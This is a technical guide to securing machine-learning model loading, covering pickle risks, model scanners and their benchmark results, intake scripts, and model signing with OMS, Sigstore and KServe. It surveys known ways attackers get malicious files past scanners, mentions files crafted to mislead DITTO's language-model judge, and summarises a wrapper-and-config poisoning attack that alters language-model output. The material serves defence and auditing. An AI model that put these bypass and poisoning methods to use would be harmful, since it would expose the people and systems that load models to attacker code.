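- **Trust in the library.** If an attacker has tampered with the library's source code, the policy will permit the attacker's functions. This is true, but importing such a library could already run the attacker's code.
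- **Incomplete coverage.** PickleBall rejects many benign models, and users may respond by loosening the policy. The 51 rejections support this.
- **Upkeep.** Someone has to regenerate the policy whenever the library changes, using analysis software that takes effort to set up. Kellas and colleagues reply that each run takes under 30 seconds, which answers only part of the complaint.
- **Reuse of permitted functions.** An attacker may be able to do harm with functions that the policy allows. Kellas and colleagues accept this, though they knew of no such attacks. In their own example, the file chooses which filename `read_weights_to_tensor` opens.

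Ohayon and colleagues also say that PickleBall needs verified benign models to create its policies. That seems mistaken, since the policies come from source code and the benign models were used only to test them.

PickleBall could suit a team that depends on a library like flair, which turns off weights-only mode to load its own models. The team would still need to test PickleBall on its own files and isolate the process that loads them.

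### Scikit-learn models

Safetensors doesn't suit most scikit-learn models, because a decision tree or a chain of processing steps is more than a set of tensors. scikit-learn's *Model persistence* says ONNX may be best if the program only has to make predictions. An ONNX file describes the model as a graph of standard operations, but the format doesn't support every scikit-learn model. If the program needs the original Python object and security is a concern, *Model persistence* suggests skops.

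Before it builds anything, skops checks the types in a file and refuses any that neither it nor the user trusts. A programmer lists the unknown types, reviews them, and then names the acceptable ones:

```python
from skops.io import get_untrusted_types, load

print(get_untrusted_types(file="model.skops"))
model = load("model.skops", trusted=["labeller.features.ColourScaler"])
```

The skops documentation warns against passing the output of `get_untrusted_types` straight to `trusted`, which would approve whatever the file contains. The list of types it returns was also unreliable in versions up to 0.11.0. According to Positive Technologies' *Unknown · Scikit-Learn · CVE-2025-54412*, a file could show harmless-looking types but call something else when loaded. The skops project still advises users to load only files from sources they trust.

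MLflow, a tool for tracking and storing models, can save scikit-learn models with skops, but it still uses pickle for SHAP explainers, which people often store with a model to explain its predictions. Setting `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION=false` blocks these explainers from loading.

Converting an old scikit-learn pickle requires loading it once in an isolated process. If the team still has the training data, retraining a small model may be quicker, and it avoids opening the old file.

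### How migrations go wrong

**Blanket allowlists.** After enough failed loads, someone may write a loop that imports every name returned by `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` and adds it to the allowlist. Whoever made the file then decides what the allowlist contains, and the imports can run code before the load begins. A fixed list of common classes is much less dangerous, but it tends to stay in place. geowatch, a toolkit for analysing satellite images, adds such a list with a helper function that its documentation calls a "stop gap". Auditors should ask which checkpoint each entry is for, and remove the entry once the team has converted that checkpoint.

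Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` gets a broken job running again in a minute, which is probably why someone added it to the invented project's Dockerfile. But it stays in place and also affects calls that programmers add later. If one old file needs an unrestricted load, the conversion script should pass `weights_only=False` in that call, where Semgrep and reviewers can find it.

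**Old version pins.** A line such as `torch<2.6` in a requirements file also makes old checkpoints load again. It restores the unrestricted default and keeps both flaws that Zhou found in weights-only mode. Reviewers can easily miss this because the line looks like routine compatibility work. The auditor should search requirements files, lock files and Dockerfiles for upper limits on `torch`, and for exact pins of `torch` below 2.10.0 or `skops` at or below 0.11.0. Any that must stay need a recorded exception.

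## Scanning model files before they are loaded

A model scanner inspects a model file for signs of malicious content without loading it. This is useful for new downloads, which aren't covered by converting a team's existing checkpoints. A code audit can confirm that `convert.py` loads public models with the right settings, but not what the next downloaded file contains.

A scanner belongs at intake, where a file first enters the organisation. The page for Protect AI's *ModelScan*, a widely used scanner, also recommends scanning after training and before deployment. Those later scans can catch a file that someone replaced in storage, but they come too late to protect the machine that first opened the original. Converting a pickle to safetensors also loads it, so the scan has to come first.

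In the hypothetical project, downloads should go into a folder that only the scanning job can read. The job records each file's digest, scans the file and copies it out of the folder only if it passes. The job doesn't need credentials or internet access and shouldn't have them, because a malicious file could exploit the scanner itself.

A scan by the site that hosts a model doesn't replace scanning the file before loading it. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found 685 pickle-based files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, all in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

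### How scanners judge a file

PickleScan, built by Matthieu Maitre and used by Hugging Face, reads a pickle's opcodes and compares the globals they import with a list of dangerous functions. It labels unfamiliar names "suspicious" rather than dangerous. Protect AI's ModelScan applies the same idea to more formats, including Keras and TensorFlow files.

The names of the functions a model file uses are often not enough to show whether the file is malicious. Attackers can misuse `getattr`, for example, but many YOLO image models use it to fetch an ordinary part of the model.

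Fickling, from Trail of Bits, translates a pickle into Python code that a reviewer can read. It also checks the pickle's imports against an allowlist, described in the company's *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). To build the list, Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and kept the imports it judged harmless. A permitted import can't run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects or start another deserialisation. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones, but Trail of Bits had made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones.

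According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026), a bug kept the allowlist check in Fickling's safety analysis from taking effect in versions up to 0.1.11, so a team that relies on the check needs 0.1.12 or later.

Promptfoo's ModelAudit combines an allowlist with separate checks for each format. Chhabria, in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, counts more than 42 supported formats, compared with about eight for ModelScan, four for PickleScan and two for Fickling. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities*, 2026).

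SafePickle, the scanner that Ohayon and colleagues propose, uses a classifier trained on labelled files instead of a list. The classifier's inputs are the shares of a file's opcodes that are REDUCE, GLOBAL and so on. The best version was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. SafePickle doesn't use function names, so its warnings can't show a reviewer which function to look at.

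DITTO, built by researchers at four universities, examines how a file uses each function:

1. The machine-learning framework opens the file as usual, so DITTO gets the same pickle that a real load would use.
2. DITTO takes over before the pickle runs and steps through its opcodes. If a global isn't on the allowlist of PyTorch's weights-only mode, DITTO records what the file would do with it, without importing or calling it.
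3. It discards the steps that have nothing to do with those globals.
4. A language model reads what remains and judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or attacking the machine.

In one malicious file, DITTO cut 258 recorded steps to two, which showed the file importing `eval` and calling it on a string of code.

### Why forbidden lists miss cases

A list of forbidden functions is complete only if it includes every harmful function in Python's standard library and in every package on the loading machine. Many functions can run code as a side effect of their main purpose, and new releases add more. An attacker needs only one that is missing from the list. GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) records that PickleScan 1.0.3's list lacked at least seven standard-library modules that can run code, so the scanner reported malicious files as clean when they used those modules.

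The scanner also has to read the file as the loader does, or it may inspect the wrong content or none at all. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws that let malicious models past PickleScan, two of them caused by the scanner reading files differently from the loader. PickleScan 0.0.31 fixed all three. Liu and colleagues had found the same kind of weakness when they compared scanners with the loading paths of the main frameworks.

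Researchers have bypassed scanners many times. Chhabria counted more than 60 published security advisories for PickleScan and 12 for Fickling by March 2026, and Cisco notes that many of the issues people file against pickle scanners are bypasses. A high count partly reflects how closely people have examined a tool, so a scanner with no advisories isn't necessarily safer.

JFrog still prefers a well-maintained blocklist to an allowlist, arguing that an allowlist slows down work and tempts developers to switch off the check. The company sells its own scanner, but the number of false alarms in independent tests partly supports its argument.

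### What happened when researchers compared scanners

Most comparisons score a scanner only on the files for which it returns a verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) also counted the scans that returned none. The eBay researchers built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped them into 145 families, so that renamed copies of one file counted once. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and ten were deliberately damaged. The table leaves out the damaged families because they had no correct verdict.

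| Scanner | Malicious: flagged | Malicious: no result | Harmless: passed | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.6 | 22 | 48 | 45 | 0 | 20 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.52 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Fickling 0.1.12 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 15 |

ModelScan made no mistakes on the 67 families it judged, which gives it a perfect F1 score, a measure that combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) and recall (the share of malicious files found). But the score leaves out the 48 malicious families that ModelScan didn't finish scanning. Time limits probably weren't the cause, since ModelScan had 60 seconds per file and 95% of its runs took about 16 seconds or less.

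Fickling and ModelAudit flagged all 48 of those families. For Fickling, this is weak evidence that it is worth adding as a second scanner, because it also flagged every harmless family it judged. A program that called every file malicious would have done as well. Lan and colleagues point out that the scanners raised these false alarms because the harmless files contained custom objects, and the warnings were about what such a file could do.

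On these files, how a team handles unfinished scans matters more than which scanner it picks. If the team rejects every file that ModelScan can't finish scanning, it blocks all 70 malicious families but also 20 of the 65 harmless ones. If it treats unfinished scans as clean, it accepts 48 malicious families. ModelAudit also blocks all 70, but rejects 60 of the harmless ones. The researchers made all the files themselves, so these proportions don't predict results on real models.

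Chhabria reports no false positives for ModelAudit in a final run on 100 real models. This was an easier test because Promptfoo had already removed false alarms on real models over several rounds. Promptfoo also counts a broad range of warnings as correct. Some of the models it presents as real detections contain `torch.storage._load_from_bytes`, which is normal in tensors saved with plain pickle, and the article gives no evidence that these files are malicious.

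In *Detecting AI Pickling*, a study for the security training organisation SANS, Nice (2026) asked whether a company could use static scanning to decide which public models to admit to its internal registry. Nice made clean and poisoned files in three serialisation formats and examined them with `pickletools`, Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan. Scanning could detect the inserted code, but some tools flagged harmless models and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concluded that a pass/fail gate relying on one tool is "brittle".

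Qin and colleagues used mostly real models, 959 of them harmless and 92 malicious. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner managed to scan:

| Scanner | Files scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.2 s |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.2 s |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.2 s |
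| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.2 s |

DITTO did much better than the others, but the same researchers built both it and the benchmark. The benchmark includes attacks of a kind they had discovered, and 21 harmless files they chose because Hugging Face had labelled them unsafe.

DITTO's results also depend on its language model. The table shows its results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. Three runs with DeepSeek produced 20 false alarms, and in 7 of them the model's reasoning described a harmless file but its verdict was "likely malicious". A file could also contain text meant to mislead the language model. DITTO passed Qin and colleagues' tests of this, but those tests were only preliminary. A team that changes the language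 model should test DITTO again.

SafePickle's results are weaker than its abstract suggests. On Ohayon and colleagues' own collection of 727 files, its random forest passed 96.9% of the harmless files but caught only 87.5% of the malicious ones, a high miss rate for a scanner that decides which files get loaded. The version trained on that collection passed only 60.8% of the harmless files in the PickleBall researchers' dataset. SafePickle's F1 score on that dataset was 81.2%, below PickleScan's 86.8%, but the abstract compares it only with PickleBall, which scored 76.1%. SafePickle did detect all nine files that its developers recreated from Liu and colleagues' work. Its code is proprietary, so a team would have to rebuild it to try it.

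The same scanner can look excellent in one study and useless in another. This table shows the share of harmless files that each one flagged:

| Scanner | Lan and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Ohayon and colleagues, own files | Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 0% | 4.9% | 100% | 100% |
| PickleScan | Not tested | 28.7% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Fickling | 100% | 99.5% | 14.3% | 42.9% |

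The studies used different files, and they probably also ran the tools differently or counted different messages as warnings. A team can get a more useful figure by scanning about 100 models it already trusts, using its planned intake settings, and counting the warnings and failed scans.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

Suppose a company takes in 10,000 model files a year, of which 10 are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will correctly flag 9 files and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its roughly 109 warnings, or about 8%, are real, and one malicious file gets through.

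The next table repeats the calculation with the error rates from Qin and colleagues' test, assuming that every scan finishes:

| Scanner | Real warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real | Malicious files passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| DITTO | 10 | 70 | 13% | 0 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 490 | 2% | 1 |
| PickleScan | 10 | 2,867 | 0.3% | 0 |

In Qin and colleagues' benchmark, about 93% of DITTO's warnings were correct. At the company, the figure is 13% with the same error rates, because only 0.1% of its files are malicious, compared with about 9% in the benchmark. Precision and F1 scores from a benchmark therefore don't apply to the files a company receives.

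The assumption of 10 malicious files may be too high for a company that uses only popular models. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 pickle files in the repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, and labelled 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious, but they didn't check the other scanned files for missed attacks, so the true rate is unknown.

One person would need about 12 working weeks to check PickleScan's false alarms in this example, at ten minutes each. The reviewer would probably start approving files without looking long before finishing. The best remedy is to use the safetensors version of a model wherever there is one, so that there are fewer pickles to scan.

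### What to do with each result

ModelScan returns a different exit code for each kind of result: 0 for a clean scan, 1 for findings, 2 for a failed scan, 3 if it supports none of the files and 4 for a usage error. An intake job can use these codes directly:

```sh
timeout 120 modelscan -p "$FILE"
case $? in
  0) next=continue ;;
  1) next=review ;;
  *) next=refuse ;;
esac
```

The last line also rejects the file if the scan times out or ModelScan isn't installed. A script that checks only for exit code 1 would accept the file in both cases.

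The source code of Docs.rs' *securegit 0.8.5* turns ModelScan's code 3 into an empty list of findings, as it does for a clean file. That makes sense when scanning a source repository with no models in it, but at intake it would let an unscanned model through. Palo Alto Networks' *Viewing Scan Results* describes a commercial scanner with a separate `ERROR` outcome and a count of skipped files.

| Result | What to do |
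|---|---|
| Clean | Continue to the next check, and load the file with the same restrictions as before |
| Warning | Hold the file until a person has reviewed it |
| Crash, timeout or partial scan | Fix any fault in the scanner's installation and retry once, then refuse the file |
| Unsupported format | Refuse the file, unless the team has a separate procedure for that format |

A clean result means only that the scanner found nothing it recognises as unsafe. It is never a reason to set `weights_only=False`, and it doesn't cover Python files in the same repository or weights altered to make the model misbehave. The team should store the result with the file's digest and the scanner's version, and rescan its stored models after a scanner update.

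A scanner can also return a clean exit code after skipping files. PickleScan's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists no separate exit code for unsupported files, and PickleScan's filters can exclude files from a scan. The job should compare the number of files scanned with the number it submitted. ModelScan lists skipped files when run with `--show-skipped`.

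Someone reviewing a warning should first look for a safetensors version, which may make the review unnecessary. If there isn't one, they can use Fickling or `pickletools` to see which function the file would call and with what arguments, then decide whether the model needs that call to load. If the answer isn't clear, the team should refuse the file. Any approval should apply only to that file's digest, because approving a function such as `getattr` for all files would also let attackers use it.

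A file that fails to scan should be refused, even though most such files are probably just damaged or unusual. If a failed scan counted as a pass, an attacker would only have to make a file that crashes the scanner, and the loader might still open it. JFrog also advises removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. A clean result from a second scanner shouldn't overturn the refusal, because that scanner may also read the file differently from the loader. The team can ask the supplier for a safetensors copy instead.

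Safetensors files need their own procedure, because ModelScan doesn't support the format and the script above would reject them. The intake job can open them with the safetensors library and reject any that don't load.

The team can test the gate with harmless files, such as a checkpoint cut off halfway and a text file renamed to `model.pt`. The gate should reject both. If either gets through, the script is treating a missing scan result as a clean one.

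## Requiring signed models from approved sources

A scan result applies only to the bytes that the scanner read. If someone with write access to the model bucket replaces a checkpoint after it passes the scan, the next program to load that path gets the new file. The intake job recorded the old file's digest, but that helps only if something compares it with the file before each load.

Digests, pinned revisions and signatures let a team refuse files it hasn't approved. These checks don't examine what a file would do, so the team still needs its scanner and restricted loading.

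### What each check shows

| Check | What a successful result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | The file is identical to the one whose digest the team recorded | Who made the file, and whether it was harmless to begin with |
| Pinned revision | The program asked the host for one exact version | Whether the host sent the right bytes, unless something also checks their digests |
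| Signature | Someone who controls a particular key or account signed these files | Whether the signer examined them, and whether this is the version the team wants |

The 148-byte safetensors file from the conversion example shows why a digest is useful. Its last four bytes hold the weight 2.0, and changing only the final byte to zero turns that weight into 0.0. The safetensors library still loads the file because every size and position in it is correct, but the file's SHA-256 digest no longer matches the original's.

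Pinning a model to a revision keeps out later changes, including any made by someone who has hijacked the publisher's account. It also keeps out the publisher's fixes, so someone has to review and update the pin.

A signed file can still be malicious. An attacker can sign a harmful model under their own name, and an automated release job may sign whatever it finds in its output folder. A valid signature therefore means little until the team has specified whose signature it expects. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats signatures as claims that someone makes about a model, and leaves each user to decide which claims to trust. The coalition argues that this approach makes it easier to react when part of the supply chain is compromised.

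### Signing a folder of files

A model is usually a folder containing weights, configuration and sometimes Python code. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, avoids this by signing a list of all the files together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that works like this:

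1. The signing tool computes a digest for every file in the folder.
2. It writes the filenames and digests in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
5. The recipient's tool checks the signature and the signer, computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest.

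For the invented project's photo-labelling model, the manifest might contain these entries, with shortened digests:

```
config.json         sha256  51c0...
labels.json         sha256  e7a2...
model.safetensors   sha256  08fd...
```

If an attacker edits `config.json`, its digest no longer matches the manifest, so verification fails. If the attacker also puts the new digest in the manifest, the signature no longer matches. The attacker can then sign the altered manifest with their own key, which produces a valid signature from the wrong signer.

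Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes three layers in the signature file. The innermost is the manifest, which lists the covered files as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. A DSSE envelope holds the manifest and the signature. A Sigstore bundle wraps the envelope and adds the information needed for verification. An auditor can therefore expect to find the manifest inside the `.sig` file.

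**Keys and identities.** The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that removes the need to keep a long-lived private key. With Sigstore, a person logs in through an existing Google or GitHub account, for example. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that account, and records the signature in a public log. These commands sign a folder and verify it:

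```sh
model_signing sign sigstore --signature=product-labeller.sig product-labeller

model_signing verify product-labeller --signature product-labeller.sig \
  --identity "$SIGNER" --identity_provider "$ISSUER"
```

An automated job can sign under its own identity. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* shows that a GitHub Actions identity includes the repository, workflow file and branch. Anyone who can change that workflow on that branch can produce an accepted signature, so the auditor should check who can merge there. For a Google Cloud service account, the auditor should check who can use the account.

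A thief can sign models with a stolen private key until every verifier stops accepting it. Sigstore avoids that problem, but someone who takes over a signer's account can still sign, and the public log reveals who signed and when. Clusters without internet access can use keys or certificates, and OMS also works with a private Sigstore installation.

### One policy for one model

The verification command above takes an expected signer, but no expected model name or version. A complete policy needs all of them. This invented example uses the team's own format, with the signer's identity and the digest shortened:

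```yaml
model: product-labeller
version: "3.2.0"
signer: "shop-vision/models/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main"
issuer: "GitHub Actions"
signature_sha256: "9c1e..."
files: "every file in the folder, including configuration and Python"
```

`signature_sha256` is the digest of the approved signature file. Because that file contains the manifest, pinning its digest fixes the exact contents of version 3.2.0. The policy, and any other digest used for checking, should be stored in a repository where changes need review, not in the bucket beside the model.

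A launch script can enforce the policy before anything loads the model:

```sh
set -eu
echo "$SIG_SHA256  $MODEL.sig" | sha256sum --check --strict
model_signing verify "$MODEL" --signature "$MODEL.sig" \
  --identity "$SIGNER" --identity_provider "$ISSUER"
exec python serve.py --model "$MODEL"
```

`set -e` stops the script if either check fails, so the server never starts. The auditor should look for options that make the verifier ignore some files. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed any files before they verify its models, and the verifier would miss such changes in an ignored path.

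For a team that pins each model's digest, the signature is most useful when someone first approves a version, because the reviewer needs evidence that the files came from the release workflow. A team that accepts new releases automatically can't pin each digest in advance, so it has to rely on the signer and version instead.

The meaning of a signature depends on where the model came from:

| Source | Who signs | What the team learns |
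|---|---|---|
| The team's own training | The release workflow | The files came through that workflow |
| A publisher who signs | The publisher; the team verifies at intake | The publisher released these files |
| A publisher who doesn't sign | The team's approval job | The team approved these bytes, which shows nothing about who made them |
| A customer's upload | Nobody | Nothing, so the process that loads it has to be isolated |

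The approval job should never load a model. If `convert.py` could sign its own output, a malicious checkpoint that took over the conversion could use the team's identity to sign anything. A separate job can confirm that the output is a valid safetensors file and then sign it. This check won't detect altered weights, but it stops the attacker from getting a pickle approved.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests that model-sharing sites could verify signatures and display the results. Users who rely on that display have to trust the site, and the display doesn't cover anything that happens to the file after the download.

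### Where the check has to run

Many teams use Kubernetes admission control, which controls whether a cluster accepts a pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together), to refuse unsigned container images. The same check can miss an unsigned model, because admission control works from a description of the pod and the model's bytes may arrive only after the cluster has accepted the pod.

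*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this problem in KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes. KServe can take models from sources including cloud buckets, web addresses, Git repositories, Hugging Face and container images. When the source is a bucket or Hugging Face, a component called the storage initializer downloads the model inside the new pod and exits before the model server starts.

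| How the model arrives | What downloads it | Can admission control tie the approved reference to the bytes? | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A container image run beside the server (`oci://`) | The container runtime | Yes | Available |
| A container image mounted as a volume (`oci+native://`) | Kubernetes, through the container runtime | Yes | Merged into KServe |
| A container image that KServe fetches itself (`oci+fetch://`) | The storage initializer | No | Under review |
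| Files from a bucket or hub (`s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://`) | The storage initializer | No | Available |

If the answer is "yes", the pod's specification must name the image by digest. Admission control can then check a signature for that digest, and the container runtime fetches content that matches it. A tag such as `latest` doesn't guarantee that the runtime fetches the same image whose signature was checked.

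The mounted-volume method relies on a Kubernetes feature, proposed in *KEP-4639*, that lets a pod use files from a container image without building them into the server's own image. Kubernetes turned the feature on by default in version 1.35 and declared it stable in 1.36. Kliukovkin says that Kyverno and Sigstore's policy controller, which check images at admission, need custom configuration to find an image named as a volume. Without it, a team could have a working policy for its server images and never check the model images mounted beside them.

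The `oci+fetch://` method is easy to misjudge because the model is still a container image with a digest, but KServe's own code downloads it after admission control has finished. The pod spec contains the image's name only as an argument to the storage initializer.

For models from a bucket or hub, the signature check has to run in the component that handles the downloaded bytes. If an admission tool instead looks up which version a Hugging Face branch points to and checks a signature for it, the branch could point to a different version by the time the model is downloaded. The Diffusers timing flaw came from the same kind of gap between check and download.

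Kliukovkin wrote the two new delivery methods and proposed a verification feature for the storage initializer. As of July 2026, KServe had merged `oci+native://` but was still reviewing `oci+fetch://` (pull request 5739) and the verification feature (proposal 5789). Before relying on either, a team should check its current status and the release notes for the installed version of KServe. KServe had also merged a feature that decrypts models inside protected hardware, which keeps a model secret but doesn't show that anyone approved it.

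Until KServe has built-in verification, a team can deliver its models as container images named by digest, or run a launch script like the one above in the pod. `train.py` and the notebooks don't go through KServe, so they need the check in the shared `load_checkpoint` function or in the script that starts them.

None of this helps if an attacker can edit the service's definition and remove the check, so the audit evidence includes the list of people who can change KServe services.

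### Refusing to start when verification fails

In Kliukovkin's design, enforce mode stops the pod from starting after any verification error, including a missing signature file, a verifier crash or a failure to reach the service that supplies the verifier's trusted keys. An attacker who controls the bucket can delete a signature as easily as alter a model, so a verifier that skipped unsigned models would give no protection.

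Failing closed lets someone who can write to the bucket stop new pods from starting by damaging a file, and an outage at the signing service may also stop them. Kliukovkin explicitly accepts this trade-off, and it seems right for a service that would otherwise load an attacker's model. Pods that are already serving aren't affected, but an overloaded service couldn't add copies during the outage. The team should find out in advance what its verifier does when it can't reach the network.

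Warning-only mode starts the pod even if verification fails, and reports the failure as a status, an event and a metric. It helps identify which models still lack signatures. Kliukovkin treats it as a temporary migration stage with no integrity guarantee. An auditor who finds it in production should record the service as unprotected and ask when enforcement will begin.

In the proposal, each Kubernetes namespace, typically one team's part of the cluster, can have its own mode, but only someone with cluster-wide rights can change that mode. Otherwise a team facing a failed deployment could switch its namespace to warnings without telling anyone.

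### Replayed versions and later changes

Suppose the team withdrew version 3.1.0 of its photo-labelling model because customers could crash it with a damaged image. An attacker with access to the bucket copies the old folder and its genuine signature over version 3.2.0. Every digest matches and the signer is correct, so verification succeeds. The attacker could also substitute a different model that the same workflow signed, such as an unfinished experiment.

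The policy above blocks both substitutions because it pins the signature file. Teams that accept new versions automatically need a signed name and version to compare. OMS has an optional section for custom fields, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues wrote that support for it was still to come. In the meantime, a small `release.json` file in the model folder could hold both values, since the signature covers every file there. The launch script would read it after verification and refuse any version below the policy's minimum.

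Kliukovkin's proposal ties the policy to the model's name and, where available, its version, but lists protection against old releases as an open question. If the team deliberately goes back to 3.1.0, it should change the policy through the usual review. An emergency option that accepts any older version would also let an attacker supply one.

A file can also change after it passes the check. The storage initializer writes the model to a volume that other containers in the pod may share. A malicious container, or a person with permission to run commands inside the pod, could alter the files before the server loads them. Kliukovkin's design mounts the volume read-only in the server's container, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

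Restarts lengthen the gap between verifying a model and loading it. If only the model server's container restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the initializer again, and the server reloads the same files without another check. A cache that records which paths passed verification has a similar problem, because a path may now hold something else, so the cache should record the digest that passed. On a training machine, a job can copy the model to a folder that only it can write to, then verify and load that copy.

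### The cost of hashing 140 GB

Teams sometimes skip verification because hashing a large model sounds slow. Kliukovkin measured the cost by downloading test files from a local object store. The larger set was about as big as a language model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
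| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added no measurable time, and the 0.6 seconds it seems to save at 140 GB is noise. A single processor core can compute SHA-256 faster than the data arrived. For the 140 GB download, hashing afterwards added almost 20 minutes, or 53%, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. With 14 GB it added only 7%, since much of the data was still in the machine's 32 GB of memory.

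The 53% depends heavily on the disk. Reading 140 GB in the extra 1,186 seconds works out at about 118 MB a second, close to the test disk's limit of 131 MB a second, so a faster disk would shorten the second pass. The figures also cover only the digests. Kliukovkin didn't measure the time needed to check the signature, which doesn't grow with the size of the model.

The launch script above makes a second pass over the files because `model_signing` reads them from disk. This hardly matters for a small image model, but a team serving very large models should compute the digests as the files arrive, or use container images.

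Container images can also make models start faster, which may persuade engineers who care little about signatures. When a machine already held the 140 GB image, KServe served a first prediction from a new pod in 11.7 seconds with `oci+native://`. Downloading from the bucket again took 2,441.6 seconds. The first pull of the image took 4,585.5 seconds, compared with 2,318.8 for a bucket download, so the method saves time only when a machine starts the same model more than once. These tests used one machine with local storage, and Kliukovkin wrote the method that did best, but the code and data are public.

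Computing digests on a GPU wouldn't have sped up these downloads, because the CPU already hashed the files as fast as they arrived. It might help a server that reloads weights from very fast local disks. If the GPU hashed the weights as they entered its memory, it could also detect changes made on the volume after an earlier check. The GPU would still need approved digests to compare against, and this check wouldn't cover Python or configuration files that the CPU reads.

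A trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a chip, can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Kliukovkin describes Atlas, a research system that combines such hardware with public logs to record a model's whole history. This gives stronger evidence of how the model was made, but requires particular hardware at each stage. Most teams should start with a digest check in the storage initializer, because it needs no new infrastructure.

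### Signing the weights alone

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that alters the files around a model's weights but not the weights themselves. The attacker changes a wrapper, the script that prepares prompts and formats answers, and pairs it with a configuration file. When the two match, the wrapper changes the model's output, for example by adding a banner.

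Arif and colleagues tried this on 15 language and vision-language models. Without any defence, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases on the five models in the main comparison. When signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper or configuration, it still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases.

Signing the weights can't stop an unsigned script from running, so the drop is not evidence of partial protection. The researchers attribute failures to how the output was displayed, parsed or filtered. Their version of the attack is less practical because it needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, but a simpler change to an unsigned script would get past the same signature.

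Arif and colleagues say that including the wrapper and configuration in the signature blocks the attack. It does if the attacker changes the files after a trusted publisher has signed them. In their scenario, though, a malicious developer re-uploads the whole bundle and could also sign it, so the policy has to reject unfamiliar signers.

Unsigned configuration can be as dangerous as unsigned code, as the `config.json` flaw in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) showed. For the invented project, the signed folder should contain every file the loader reads: weights, label names, image-processing settings, configuration and any Python modules. `serve.py` is outside that folder, in the server's container image, which needs its own signature or pinned digest.

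### Quantised and converted copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the weights its publisher signed. Quantising stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. This changes the weights file, so the original signature can't verify the copy, which is often made by someone other than the publisher.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat the quantisation and get the same file. They examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None of the 198 suitable ones recorded enough about how its files were made to do this. That result was almost certain because GGUF has no field for details of the software build. Only 19 model pages named the release of llama.cpp, the usual quantisation program.

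Some of the copies can be reproduced exactly. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the number format for each part of the model, seven matched exactly on ordinary x86 processors. Publishers could easily record both details.

Whoever makes a quantised copy can sign it, but that shows only who made it. A dishonest maker can sign a copy with a hidden change just as easily, and nothing in the signature connects the copy to the publisher's weights. A team therefore has two reasonable choices:

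- verify the original, quantise it in an isolated job, and sign the result under the team's own identity
- approve the copy's maker as a separate source, without treating the publisher's signature as evidence about the copy

If the team quantises models itself, it should keep the digest of the original, the quantisation program's version and build settings, the format of each tensor, and any calibration file. This file records how the model behaved on sample text, and quantisation programs use it to give the most precision to the weights that need it. The team has to keep the file itself because recomputing it from the same text may not give the same numbers. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one, the numbers differed slightly, which changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

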